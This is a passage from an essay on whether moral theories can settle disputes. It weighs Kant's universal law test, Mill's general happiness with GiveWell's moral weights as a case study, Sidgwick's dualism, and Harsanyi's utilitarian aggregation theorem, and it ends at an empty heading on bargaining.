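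Freyenhagen (2011), in *Empty, Useless, and Dangerous?*, finds three claims in Hegel's remarks on Kant: that we can't derive particular duties from the bare idea of duty, that Kant's test can't tell us whether a proposed duty is a real one, and that immoral acts can pass it. Mill similarly complained that Kant never finds a contradiction in immoral rules, and shows only that nobody would choose the consequences of everyone following them. If Mill is right, Kant is relying on the general happiness.

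Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, defends Kant by asking what kind of contradiction he needs. On one common reading, the contradiction is logical. If everyone who needed money made false promises to repay loans, nobody would believe them and the practice of promising would die out, so we can't conceive of a world in which everyone makes such promises. This reading is vulnerable to Hegel's objection, because losing a practice is bad only if the practice was worth having.

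Korsgaard prefers a practical reading, on which a maxim fails if the agent's own purpose would fail when everyone acted on it. The man with the deposit wants to get rich by keeping money entrusted to him. If everyone kept such money, nobody would have entrusted him with any, and his plan could not work. On this reading, Kant doesn't have to show that deposits are a good thing, because the man's own plan depends on them.

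This answer to Hegel works well against cheats, but less well against someone who wants to abolish the institution. A man who thinks private wealth is wrong might refuse to return deposits to destroy people's trust in them. If everyone did the same, he would get what he wanted. So Hegel was right that the test can't decide between two people who disagree about whether an institution should exist.

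Violence is also a problem for the logical reading. Unlike promising, killing doesn't depend on a shared practice, so it would still be possible if everyone did it. In one of Korsgaard's examples, a mother kills any child who cries at night more than average to get enough sleep. A world in which every mother did this would be horrible but conceivable.

Some Kantians concede more to Hegel. Freyenhagen describes one view on which Kant takes our duties as given and offers the test only to stop people from explaining away duties they find inconvenient. On another view, the examples in Kant's *Groundwork*, his earlier book on ethics, merely illustrate duties that his readers already accepted. Both are respectable defenses of Kant, but if either is correct, the test is much more useful to people who agree about their duties and are tempted to make exceptions for themselves than to people who disagree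 about what their duties are.

Kant also holds that a maxim fails if we can conceive of a world in which everyone follows it but can't will that world. Hegel's example of property doesn't address this test, and *Moral Law, Conscience and Reconciliation* argues that he was attacking only the test of whether a universal maxim is conceivable. Kant's example is a refusal to help strangers in distress. Most people could not will that nobody help strangers, because they may need help one day. But Parfit notes that the rich and powerful, who have bodyguards and personal attendants, could rationally will it. Kantians can get the same answer from everyone by requiring people to choose as if they didn't know their own position, but this adds a requirement to the test.

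### How the three versions do on the four tests

| Highest value | Same aim for all | Gives a verdict | Same verdict whoever applies it | Gives the loser a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One's own happiness, or "I hold Milan" | No | No | No | No |
| Everyone's happiness | Yes | Usually | Not reliably | Only if the loser shares the aim |
| Kant's universal law | Same law, but each applies it to their own conduct | Against cheats, but not between fair claims | For clear cases of cheating | Only if the loser accepts the law |

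"I hold Milan" gives each king a goal but does nothing to settle their dispute. The loser's only reason to accept the result is that he is too weak to resist it. Charles's army captured Francis at Pavia in 1525, and the next year Francis signed a treaty giving up his claim to Milan. He repudiated it once he was free.

If both kings put everyone's happiness first, the loser has a better reason to accept the result, provided he believes that the winner's rule serves this shared aim. But if Francis and Charles judge the happiness of the Milanese as differently as Kant expected, the loser will think that the other side is mistaken, and the general happiness will give him a reason to try again.

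Kant's law is harder to classify. It is the same for everyone, but it requires each person to keep her own conduct lawful, so a Kantian would not tell one lie to prevent two other lies. Strictly speaking, that makes the law agent-relative. But it causes much less conflict than the kings' aims do, because Ana can act lawfully without stopping Ben from doing so.

It also leaves many disputes open. A king who seizes cities wants to keep them, and he couldn't count on keeping any if every king did the same. On Korsgaard's reading, the law would therefore seem to forbid both kings from taking Milan by force, but it doesn't determine which has the better claim. In the same way, Ana can will that every council put harvests first and Ben that every council put health first, and neither is cheating.

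Kant was confident that anyone could apply his law, because he thought what duty requires is plain to everyone, while lasting advantage is hard to foresee even with knowledge of the world. This is believable when someone is tempted to cheat. A man who wins at cards by cheating must despise himself as soon as he thinks about what he did, whereas one who loses may be annoyed with himself. It is much less believable when someone refuses to help strangers, since the answer may depend on how rich that person is.

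The cheat has a reason to accept a verdict against him, because the law comes from his own reason and doesn't depend on anyone else's interests. But Kant doesn't derive the law from anything more basic. He calls our awareness of it a "fact of reason" that forces itself on us, and he thinks that even someone who breaks the law recognises it. If a man sincerely reported that he found no such law in himself, Kant could only reply that the man hadn't looked properly.

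## Mill's general happiness as the umpire between moral rules

Kant doubted that people who put everyone's happiness first would agree about what it required, but John Stuart Mill thought they would agree well enough to settle conflicts that other moral systems leave open. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill holds that actions are right so far as they tend to produce happiness and wrong so far as they tend to produce unhappiness. By happiness he means pleasure and the absence of pain, and he counts everyone's. He says that a person choosing between their own happiness and other people's should be as impartial as a kindly spectator with no stake in the outcome. Two people who accept this principle therefore have the same aim, unlike the two kings.

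### The argument for an umpire

Mill reasons that people act for the sake of ends, so it is natural to suppose that rules of action get their character from the end they serve. Some of his opponents relied instead on a moral sense, but the more careful among them admitted that it supplies only general principles and can't perceive what is right in a particular case. They had to apply laws to cases just as he did, yet they seldom listed their laws and hardly ever tried to trace them to a common source. Mill argues in the first chapter that morality needs either one fundamental principle or, if there are several, a fixed order of precedence among them.

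Mill gives his main reason at the end of the second chapter. Every rule of conduct needs exceptions, and under every moral system people sometimes have conflicting duties. If all duties come from utility, people can ask which of the conflicting duties serves it better. If each moral law has its own authority, there is "no common umpire" to decide between them, and arguments that one law outranks another are little better than sophistry. Mill suspects that people who make such arguments usually rely on the general happiness without admitting it, and otherwise follow their own desires. He concedes that his standard may be difficult to apply, but says that a difficult standard is better than none.

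Mill doesn't want people to apply the standard of general happiness often. He compares moral rules to the signposts a traveller uses even when he knows his destination, and to the almanac sailors take to sea with the calculations already done. He calls these rules, such as those against lying, theft and murder, secondary principles. People need to turn to the general happiness only when two secondary principles conflict.

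Calling the general happiness an "umpire" overstates what Mill's argument establishes. An umpire's decision ends a dispute, but the general happiness is more like the laws of the game, which both sides have to interpret for themselves. Two people who accept it can still disagree about how it applies, just as two cricketers who know the laws can disagree about whether the ball would have hit the stumps.

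A standard that is hard to apply is also not obviously better than the alternatives. By Mill's own account, a fixed order of precedence would also settle conflicts, and it might be much easier to apply. If the general happiness is so hard to estimate that each side can read its own interests into it, it leaves room for the personal bias Mill complains about in other systems. He replies that people deceive themselves under every creed. That is true, but some standards make self-deception easier than others, and how easy this one makes it depends on how far the people who accept it agree about particular cases.

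### Bad news for a dangerously ill patient

Mill's example of such a conflict involves the rule against lying. He thinks this rule is one of the most useful we have, because nearly all social life depends on people trusting each other's word, and every lie weakens that trust a little. But he allows an exception when lying is the only way to withhold a fact and withholding it would save someone from great and undeserved harm. One of his cases is withholding bad news from a person who is dangerously ill. He adds that people should define the limits of the exception if they can, so that it doesn't spread.

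Suppose a dying patient asks her doctor whether she will recover. If he changes the subject, she will guess the answer, so he has to tell her or lie. The rule against lying favours telling her, and the rule against causing suffering favours the lie. Mill would have the doctor choose by comparing the effects on everyone's happiness.

Suppose the truth would cause the patient 10 units of distress. It would also let her settle her affairs and say goodbye, which is worth 6, and avoid damage to patients' trust in doctors, which is worth 3. The benefits total 9, less than the distress, so the doctor should lie. If the damage to trust is 5, the benefits total 11 and he should tell her. The answer depends on the damage to trust, which is the hardest figure to observe because it is spread thinly over many later patients.

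The principle still rules out some reasons for lying or telling the truth. The doctor can't lie just to spare himself an awkward conversation, because his discomfort counts for no more than anyone else's and is much smaller than what the patient has at stake. Nor can he tell her the truth just because a rule forbids all lying, or lie just because her family asked him to. If her daughter disagrees with him, they know which facts they need: whether the news would make the patient worse, whether she would rather know, and how much a lie would damage trust. But they also have to decide how much fear the chance to say goodbye is worth, and they can't learn that from facts about her illness.

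Doctors' opinions on this question have reversed. In a survey published in 1961 by Donald Oken, a Chicago psychiatrist, about 90 percent of doctors preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues asked doctors at another American hospital similar questions in the late 1970s, 97 percent preferred to tell them.

Experience can evidently change minds, as Mill expected. But the doctors of 1961 had long experience too, and nearly all of them had drawn the opposite rule from it. Some of the change may also reflect a belief that patients have a right to know, whatever it does to their happiness.

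### Where people who share the principle disagree

Effects are only one source of disagreement. People who accept the general happiness also disagree about how to measure it. Mill's teacher Jeremy Bentham, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* explains, wanted to estimate the intensity and duration of each pleasure and pain and add them up across everyone affected. Mill admits that pleasures differ from one another and that pain is a different kind of thing from pleasure. He thinks that only the feelings and judgement of experienced people can show whether a particular pleasure is worth a particular pain. (Adding one person's welfare to another's raises further problems, which Harsanyi's theorem addresses.)

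Two followers of Mill can also disagree about whose happiness counts. Mill includes "the whole sentient creation", so far as the nature of things allows. Both followers might accept this and still differ about whether fish can suffer, or how much weight to give people who are not yet born.

Mill added another source of dispute by claiming that some pleasures are better in kind than others. He counts a pleasure as higher than another if nearly everyone who has experienced both prefers it and would not give it up for any amount of the other. Suppose a town can afford a library or a swimming pool, but not both. The pool might easily win if only quantity matters, but if reading is a higher pleasure than swimming, even a very large number of happy swimmers may not outweigh a few readers.

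Here Mill does name an umpire. He refers the question to people who know both pleasures and, if they disagree, to the majority of them. But he also says that people who drift from higher pleasures to lower ones have usually lost the capacity for the higher. A swimmer who gave up poetry years ago may therefore not qualify as a judge, which would bias the decision toward poetry.

### Would people who agreed on utility agree on what is useful?

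Mill calls it a "whimsical supposition" that people could accept utility as the test of morality without any agreement about what is useful. He argues that people have had all of history to learn the effects of actions, so nobody has to work out again whether murder and theft make people unhappy. He admits that people still have much to learn, but expects the rules to keep improving.

Mill is surely right that experience has given people settled guidance about murder and theft. However, he wants them to consult the general happiness when their ordinary rules conflict, and experience has given them the least settled guidance in those cases. Experience also teaches what an action leads to, which is different from how much each result matters.

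GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities to donors, makes a good test. It isn't committed to Mill's view that only pleasure matters, but it tries to help people as much as possible with limited money, and its researchers spend thousands of hours on the evidence. According to the rough estimates in GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* (2025), a donor with $10,000 could do any one of the following:

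- double the consumption of about 15 very poor people for a year
- correct clubfoot, which causes pain and loss of mobility, in eight children
- prevent two children from dying of malaria

To compare such results, GiveWell gives each outcome a number it calls a moral weight. It published the current weights in March 2025 and last updated the page that July (GiveWell, 2025).

| Outcome | Moral weight |
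|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
| Preventing the loss of one year of healthy life to disability | 2.3 |
| Preventing a lifetime of disability from clubfoot | 30 |
| Preventing the death of a newborn | 84 |
| Preventing the death of a forty-year-old | 86 |
| Preventing the death of a five-year-old | 134 |

If the two children are five years old, the malaria programme scores 268, the clubfoot programme 240 and the cash 15. (GiveWell's full models include other benefits, such as the effect of cash on neighbours who don't receive it.)

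These weights have changed a great deal. GiveWell used to ask its staff for their own weights and use the median. In 2019 it paid the research organisation IDinsight to interview about 1,820 people living in extreme poverty in Kenya and Ghana. The interviewers asked them how much they would pay for a medicine that slightly reduced the risk of death, and had them choose between programmes that saved more lives and programmes that gave more families cash. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) reports the results. The following table compares them with the current weights for malaria deaths. Each figure is the number of people whose consumption would have to double for a year to be worth as much as preventing one death.

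| Source of the weights | Child under five | Person five or over |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Survey, willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choice between programmes | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell, current, for malaria | 116 | 73 |

The groups disagreed about the order as well as the amounts. GiveWell's earlier weights put adults ahead of young children, and survey respondents did the reverse. When choosing between programmes, 38 percent always preferred to save children's lives, even when the alternative was $10 million in cash transfers, while 8 percent always preferred the cash. Some respondents said life was sacred and nobody could compare it with money.

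Part of the gap may be error. Only about a third of respondents could say whether a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than 2 in 1,000, and some may have given the answer they thought would sound best. But better methods have not removed the difficulty. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports broadly similar results from Kenya in trials from 2025. About a quarter of respondents said they would not give up saving one more child for any number of cash transfers.

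GiveWell ended up with a compromise. After the survey, it valued preventing a death at 100, whatever the person's age. It then adjusted the figure for age, giving 60 percent of the weight to the answers of about 70 large donors, 30 percent to the years of life lost, and 10 percent to one staff member whose views were near the median (GiveWell, 2020). GiveWell says in the same document that it doesn't expect to find an objectively right answer.

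The choice of weights can change which programme comes first. If preventing a child's death is worth 47 instead of 134, and the clubfoot figure stays the same, the malaria programme's score falls from 268 to 94 and clubfoot treatment comes first by a wide margin. In GiveWell's own example, a life-saving programme is 10 times as cost-effective as cash transfers and a programme to raise incomes is 6 times as cost-effective. If GiveWell doubled the weight on consumption and held its estimate for cash fixed, both would score 12. The life-saving programme's score rises a little because healthier children tend to earn more later.

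Other rankings are more stable. The 2019 changes had little effect on the charities GiveWell recommended that year, and the 2020 changes made three of its health charities only 4 to 13 percent more cost-effective relative to cash. But most of the charities it recommends do similar kinds of good, so a change in weights tends to raise or lower their estimated cost-effectiveness together. GiveWell says it has funded more health programmes than income programmes partly because of its weights.

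Other organisations with similar aims have made different choices. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, doubled the weight it gives to health relative to income in poor countries. The Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* proposes comparing outcomes using people's own reports of their happiness and life satisfaction.

GiveWell has since allowed for more than one set of weights. In 2025 it introduced a separate threshold for income programmes, which it describes as suiting a donor who gives income gains twice the weight they have in its standard model. In GiveWell's June 2026 podcast *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty*, chief executive Elie Hassenfeld calls the weights philosophical questions without clear true answers.

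So Mill's reply is partly right. People who want to help others impartially do agree about a lot, and the malaria programme comes out well ahead of the cash in the $10,000 comparison under every set of weights in the table. But much of the remaining dispute is about how much each outcome matters, which research on effects won't settle. Mill might have referred the question to people who had experienced both of the outcomes being compared. The people in the survey know extreme poverty better than GiveWell's staff do, but nobody can draw on experience to compare being poor with being dead.

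### Why the general happiness should bind anyone

Suppose the weights are right, and a charity buys malaria medicine with money that would have gone to a poor village as cash. A woman in the village might accept every figure and still ask why the total should matter more to her than her own family. Mill raises this question in his third chapter, where a man feels that he must not rob or murder but asks why he should promote everyone's happiness if his own lies elsewhere.

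Mill answers that the same question arises for every moral standard, and that people can have the same motives for following his as for following any other. People want the approval of others and perhaps of God, and they feel the pain of a bad conscience. He hopes education will one day make concern for everyone's happiness as natural as the horror of crime is now. He concedes that conscience does not move people who lack these feelings, but says that no other morality would move them either.

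This explains how people might come to care about the general happiness, but doesn't give the woman a reason to care if she doesn't already. She may also have a good conscience and feel bound by it to look after her children.

Mill wanted laws and institutions to bring each person's interest as close as possible to the interest of all. Bentham had a similar plan for rulers, who would have to serve the public to stay in office. Where such arrangements work, they prevent conflicts between private and general happiness rather than settle them. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, rulers can deceive voters, and it is hard to see what in private life would play the part of elections.

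In his fourth chapter, Mill also argues for the principle directly. He says that each person desires his own happiness, so the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together. Even if that follows, it doesn't show that any one person should aim at the general happiness, just as the fact that every runner in a race wants to win doesn't show that any of them should want everyone to win.

### Sidgwick's two kinds of reason

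Henry Sidgwick made the problem much harder in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), because he thought that a person who put her own happiness first might be fully rational. On reflection, two principles seemed self-evident to him. One is that each person's good matters equally from an impartial point of view, so a rational person should aim at the good of all. The other is that a rational person should aim at her own greatest happiness. Sidgwick thought the difference between one person and another was real and fundamental, so it made sense for someone to care especially about how her own life went.

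The two principles conflict only if the best action for everyone is sometimes not the best for the person who does it. Sidgwick looked at the rewards and punishments that might make the two coincide, including the law, public opinion and conscience, and concluded that they often do but not always. A God who rewarded virtue could make them always coincide, but he didn't think ethics could prove that such a God exists. He called the result the dualism of practical reason, meaning that when duty and self-interest conflict, both are rational and there is no rational basis for choosing between them.

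Sidgwick saw one way to argue with an egoist. If she says that her happiness is good absolutely, and not just good for her, a utilitarian can ask why someone else's equal happiness is less good. But she can avoid the argument by claiming only that she herself ought to pursue her own happiness. She has then made no mistake about the facts, and she can allow everyone else to do the same.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer tried to decide between the two principles in 2012 by asking where they come from. Evolution would have led people to believe that they should look after themselves whether or not it was true, because those who did so left more descendants. The belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own gave no such advantage. They concluded that the impartial principle is more likely to be a product of reason, and that the case for egoism is weaker than it seems.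 Guy Kahane replied in 2014 that evolution also explains why people think their own suffering is bad. If that kind of explanation discredits egoism, it also discredits this belief, which a utilitarian can hardly do without.

Parfit offered a more modest reply in *On What Matters* (2011). He agreed with Sidgwick that people have both personal and impartial reasons, but thought they could compare the two roughly. Someone who could save many strangers' lives by enduring minor pain has decisive reason to do so. When the sacrifice is large, she may have sufficient reason to act either way. A rich donor who gives up a holiday to pay for malaria medicine is close to the first case, while the woman in the village, whose family would have eaten better for a year, is much closer to the second.

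## Harsanyi's theorem: building the top value out of the agents' own goals

Mill and Sidgwick both needed a reason for the woman in the village to care about a total that leaves her family worse off. Another approach defines the highest value as some function of the goals she and everyone else already have, so nobody has to agree with Mill that happiness is what should be counted.

Such functions are easy to find. If Ana wants good harvests and Ben wants good health, the council can aim at "harvests plus health". But it could also aim at "harvests plus a thousandth of health", or at harvests in even years and health in odd ones. The councillors still need a reason to choose one formula over another.

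The economist John Harsanyi answered part of this problem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), where he argued that a few modest assumptions about risk imply that the formula must be a weighted sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, think this may be the last century's most important contribution to ethical theory, and that the mathematics has put philosophers off.

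### Preferences between lotteries

A lottery, in this literature, is any option whose outcome depends on chance. Harsanyi's theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Society's preferences between lotteries obey them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

There are several versions of the axioms. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use these four:

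- Completeness: of any two lotteries, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes a first lottery at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, she likes the first at least as much as the third.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of something else into two lotteries doesn't change which she prefers. If Ana prefers irrigation to the clinic, she also prefers a 50 percent chance of irrigation to a 50 percent chance of the clinic, provided that the other 50 percent is the same in both cases.
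- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that probabilities can't offset it. If Ana ranks irrigation above the split and the split above the clinic, she prefers a near-certainty of irrigation to the split, and the split to a near-certainty of the clinic. (Someone who puts one value strictly first, as Rawls does with liberty, would reject this axiom.)

If Ana's preferences obey these axioms, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

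This gives the points in the councillors' table an exact meaning. Ana's 10 for irrigation and 0 for the clinic are just the ends of her scale. Her 6 for the split means she is indifferent between the split for sure and a lottery with a 60 percent chance of irrigation and a 40 percent chance of the clinic. If her scale ran from 0 to 20 instead, the split would move to 12 and her choices would stay the same.

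### Why the formula has to be a sum

Suppose that the council could also build nothing, which is worth 0 to both councillors, and compare two lotteries:

| Lottery | Expected utility for Ana | Expected utility for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 50% split, 50% nothing | 3 | 3 |
| 30% irrigation, 30% clinic, 40% nothing | 3 | 3 |

Ana and Ben are both indifferent between these lotteries, so by the third premise society is too. By the second premise, society values a lottery at the average value of its outcomes. If building nothing is worth 0 to society, half the value of the split must equal 30 percent of the value of irrigation plus 30 percent of the value of the clinic. The split is therefore worth 0.6 times the value of irrigation plus 0.6 times the value of the clinic.

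Now let irrigation be worth 10*a* to society and the clinic 10*b*. The split is then worth 6*a* + 6*b*. The same reasoning works for any option. If it gives Ana *x* points and Ben *y*, its value to society is *ax* + *by*, where *a* and *b* are the weights on the two councillors. With more people there are more terms:

social value = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

Here each *u* is one person's utility and each *w* is the weight on that person. (We can add a constant, but it makes no difference to the ranking.)

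This argument is a shortened variant of Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof, in which two people share out fruit. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, report that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, but later writers have proved the theorem in several ways. Harsanyi saw that his premises allow negative weights, since a society that wanted Ben to do badly would still be indifferent whenever everyone was. To exclude negative weights, he suggested adding the premise that society prefers an option if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative.

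The two lotteries in the table also show what can make the theorem hard to accept. In the first, Ana and Ben always do equally well. In the second, there is a 60 percent chance that one of them gets everything and the other nothing. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that people who think equality matters in itself have a principled reason to reject the third premise. They can prefer the first lottery even though each person's prospects are the same in both.

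The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. Suppose the council can't split the budget, and society is indifferent between irrigation and the clinic. By independence, it must also be indifferent between choosing irrigation and tossing a coin. But the coin toss gives Ben a chance, and most people would call that fairer. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that "Ben lost a fair draw" is a different outcome from "nobody gave Ben a chance", and should have a different number in the table. This preserves the axiom, but the councillors then have to agree on how much a fair draw is worth before they can add up the numbers.

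### The weights decide who wins

Suppose that Ana and Ben accept all the premises. Let *w* be the weight on Ana and 1 − *w* the weight on Ben.

| Weight on Ana | Irrigation | Clinic | Split | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 6 | Irrigation |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | Split |
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 6 | Clinic |

The split is always worth 6. Irrigation is worth 10*w*, so it wins if Ana's weight is above 0.6. The clinic wins if her weight is below 0.4, and the split wins in between. Which option wins therefore depends on the weights, and Harsanyi's premises don't determine them.

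Harsanyi's conditions rule out some proposals, though they don't settle the choice that divided the councillors. Suppose someone suggests a budget that leans towards the clinic and is worth 3 to Ana and 7 to Ben. None of the other three options suits both councillors better, so the weak rule they began with would not eliminate it. But a coin toss between the split and the clinic is worth 3 to Ana and 8 to Ben, so the new budget can't win under any weights.

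"Count everyone equally" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units of each person's scale. With the current scales, equal weights make the split the winner. But Ben's scale could just as well run from 0 to 20, since only its proportions describe his preferences. The totals are then 20 for the clinic, 18 for the split and 10 for irrigation, so the clinic wins, although Ben's preferences haven't changed. Doubling his scale has the same effect as doubling his weight. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) points out that we can absorb the weights into the utility functions and write the result as an unweighted sum.

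The problem also affects applied work. According to *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024), economists who evaluate policies usually average people's utilities, which gives everyone equal weight. But the theorem doesn't guarantee equal weights unless the size of each person's utility scale is meaningful.

Harsanyi used "social preferences" to mean one person's judgments about what is good for society, so Ana and Ben can have different social preferences. If Ana sincerely thinks the right weight on her interests is 0.7 and Ben thinks it is 0.3, both satisfy every premise of the theorem, but she supports irrigation and he supports the clinic. They still disagree about the budget, and they now also disagree about weights and units.

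### Ways to fix the weights

Harsanyi argued for equal weights by asking what a person would choose if she had an equal chance of being put in anyone's place, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Ana would have a 50 percent chance of being herself and a 50 percent chance of being Ben. If she is rational, she will choose the option with the highest average utility, which also has the highest total.

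This gives Ana a reason to be impartial, but she still needs a common unit. To work out the average, she has to know whether a clinic would benefit Ben as much as irrigation would benefit her. Their separate preferences don't contain this information, because Ana may prefer irrigation and Ben the clinic without either having compared being Ana with being Ben.

Harsanyi thought people could make such comparisons by ordinary inductive reasoning. If two people are alike in every respect that we can observe, he argued, we have no reason to suppose that one of them gets more satisfaction from the same things. He applied a similar principle to people who differ in some observable way, such as their sex, when there is no evidence that the difference affects their capacity for satisfaction. He admitted that this second principle is less compelling, but comparing Ana and Ben depends on it, because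 they differ in what they want and probably in much else.

Another proposal is to look for a natural unit of happiness. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends comparisons between people using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice, an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. If irrigation would raise Ana's happiness by ten noticeable steps and the clinic would raise Ben's by twenty, then Ben's scale should run to 20. This at least makes the dispute factual. But it helps only if happiness is what the councillors care about, and it favours people who notice small differences. Ana could fairly object to Ben getting a clinic because his feelings are more finely graded than hers.

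A third method avoids psychology. It gives each person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, then adds up the results with equal weights. The split wins with a total of 1.2, against 1 for each of the other two options, and doubling Ben's scale makes no difference because the method rescales it. Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of this method from axioms. One takes the best and worst outcomes from the options that are actually available, and the other takes them from everything that could happen in a setting of that kind.

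An example they take from Pearce shows how much this matters. Four kindergarten children would each get 1,001 toys under one option and 1,000 under another. Under the first, a fifth child dies of a painful illness, and under the second she is cured. If these are the only two options, each child's preferred option gets a 1 and the other a 0, so the first option wins by 4 to 1 because the method treats one extra toy as equal to a life. If we also include possible outcomes in which each of the other four children dies, the extra toy takes up only a tiny part of those children's scales, and the cure wins by nearly 5 to 4.

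The choice of unit can also reverse less dramatic decisions. In another of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35, and a policymaker is considering a law that would make it charge everyone $30. Each buyer's gain is the difference between the most they would have paid and the price they do pay.

| | Students | Adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in dollars, separate prices | 10,000 | 61,250 | 71,250 |
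| Gain in dollars, single price | 2,500 | 80,000 | 82,500 |
| Gain on a 0–1 scale, separate prices | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Gain on a 0–1 scale, single price | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Buyers do better with a single price when their gains are measured in dollars. If the two groups are the same size, buyers do better with separate prices on the 0–1 scale, where 1 is what a group would gain if the product were free. If students make up less than about 29 percent of buyers, buyers do better with a single price on both measures.

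Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu version for bargaining and the wider version for public policy. They warn that if planners could choose the context for each case, "almost any social choice can be justified". Their two rules reduce this freedom, but someone still has to choose between the rules and decide which outcomes belong to the setting. The 0–1 method also treats the gap between each person's best and worst outcomes as equally important. Ben has no reason to accept this if irrigation would improve Ana's tomatoes and the clinic would save his daughter.

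### Does utility measure well-being?

Harsanyi thought he had justified utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that his utilities describe a person's choices between lotteries, not her well-being. Those choices may depend on how she feels about risk as well as on how good each outcome would be for her.

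Suppose the split would give each councillor 3.6 units of well-being, and getting their preferred project in full would give them 10. Ana and Ben both dislike risk, so they value the split as highly as a 60 percent chance of that project. Total well-being is 7.2 under the split and 10 if either project is built in full. Total utility, as Harsanyi measures it, is 12 under the split (6 each) and 10 under a full project. Maximizing well-being would therefore mean building one project in full, while maximizing the sum of utilities would mean splitting the budget.

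Harsanyi replied impatiently that if Sen accepted the axioms, he would have to choose policies by adding up people's utilities, and that refusing to call these their welfare would be a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks that Harsanyi missed the point of the objection but was right not to be worried by it. She compares well-being to the size of a cubic package. Everyone knows what it means for one cube to be bigger than another, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of each face or twice the volume. She suggests that before decision theory, talk of one life going twice as much better than another was similarly ambiguous. On her account, Harsanyi offered an explicative definition, which made "well-being" precise without breaking with its earlier use.

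The reply is a good one if ordinary talk of well-being is indefinite in this way, which Greaves believes only tentatively. If "well-being" already referred to a definite quantity that didn't match Harsanyi's utilities, his theorem would count against utilitarianism. She mentions candidates for such a quantity, including the number of distinct levels of happiness between two states and something neuroscientists might one day measure in the brain. She finds the assumptions behind the first doubtful, and the second depends on what causes happiness.

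If Ana and Ben accept the premises, they have to rank the options by a weighted sum of these utilities, whether or not the utilities measure well-being. The objection matters more when they choose the weights. Suppose Ben becomes more cautious, and his utility for the split rises from 6 to 8. With equal weights, the total for the split rises from 12 to 14, although the clinic would do the same for his health as before. If utilities partly reflect how people feel about gambling, it's hard to see why weighting them equally would be fair. Greaves accepts a related criticism, that even if utility measures each person's well-being, Harsanyi has established only a weighted sum of it.

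### When the councillors also disagree about the odds

So far Ana and Ben have agreed on all the probabilities, as they would if the council drew lots. In practice, people with different goals often have different beliefs too, and then the theorem no longer holds.

Suppose there is a national election next month. Ana thinks the government has a 90 percent chance of winning, and Ben thinks it has a 10 percent chance. Someone proposes that the council build irrigation if the government wins and the clinic if it loses. Ana and Ben each expect 9 points from this plan, so both prefer it to the split, which gives them 6 each. But whoever wins, the plan produces 10 points in total and the split produces 12. With equal weights, a council that maximises the total has to reject a plan that both of its members prefer.

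Changing the weights might fix this example, but other bets would cause the same problem. Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in the 1990s, proved general results of this kind. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2025) summarises them as showing that, when people's beliefs differ, society can obey the axioms and respect every unanimous preference only if one person is a dictator, meaning that all the weight goes to that person's goals.

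A sensible way out is to stop deferring to unanimous preferences that rest on conflicting beliefs. Ana and Ben both like the election plan, but at least one of them is badly wrong about the election. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argued in 1998 that people have authority over their own tastes but not over the facts. If so, the council can use its own estimate of the odds and ignore Ana and Ben's agreement on the plan. But Ana and Ben then have to agree on whose estimate to use, or on a procedure for making one.

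Economists have also tried allowing beliefs to be vague. If Ana will say only that the government's chance of winning is between 50 and 90 percent, and Ben that it is between 20 and 60 percent, their ranges overlap. In a 2016 paper, Eric Danan and three colleagues showed that society can give everyone some weight only if everyone's ranges have a probability in common. The drawback is that society, like its members, may be unable to rank some options.

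Nakamura shows that overlap is no longer enough if people find some probabilities in their range more plausible than others. They must share a probability that each considers most plausible. If Ana's best estimate is 56 percent and Ben's is 55, society must again ignore one of them, even though each regards the other's estimate as reasonable. This condition is very demanding for two people who haven't discussed the evidence, and even more so for a country.

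People's goals can also be too vague for them to rank every pair of lotteries. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) extends Harsanyi's approach to such people and proposes rules that respect some kinds of agreement that earlier rules overlooked. Incomplete preferences are realistic, since few people know whether they would take a 60 percent chance of a clinic over half a clinic. But if the council's ranking is also incomplete, it may not settle the budget.

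### Bargaining without a common unit

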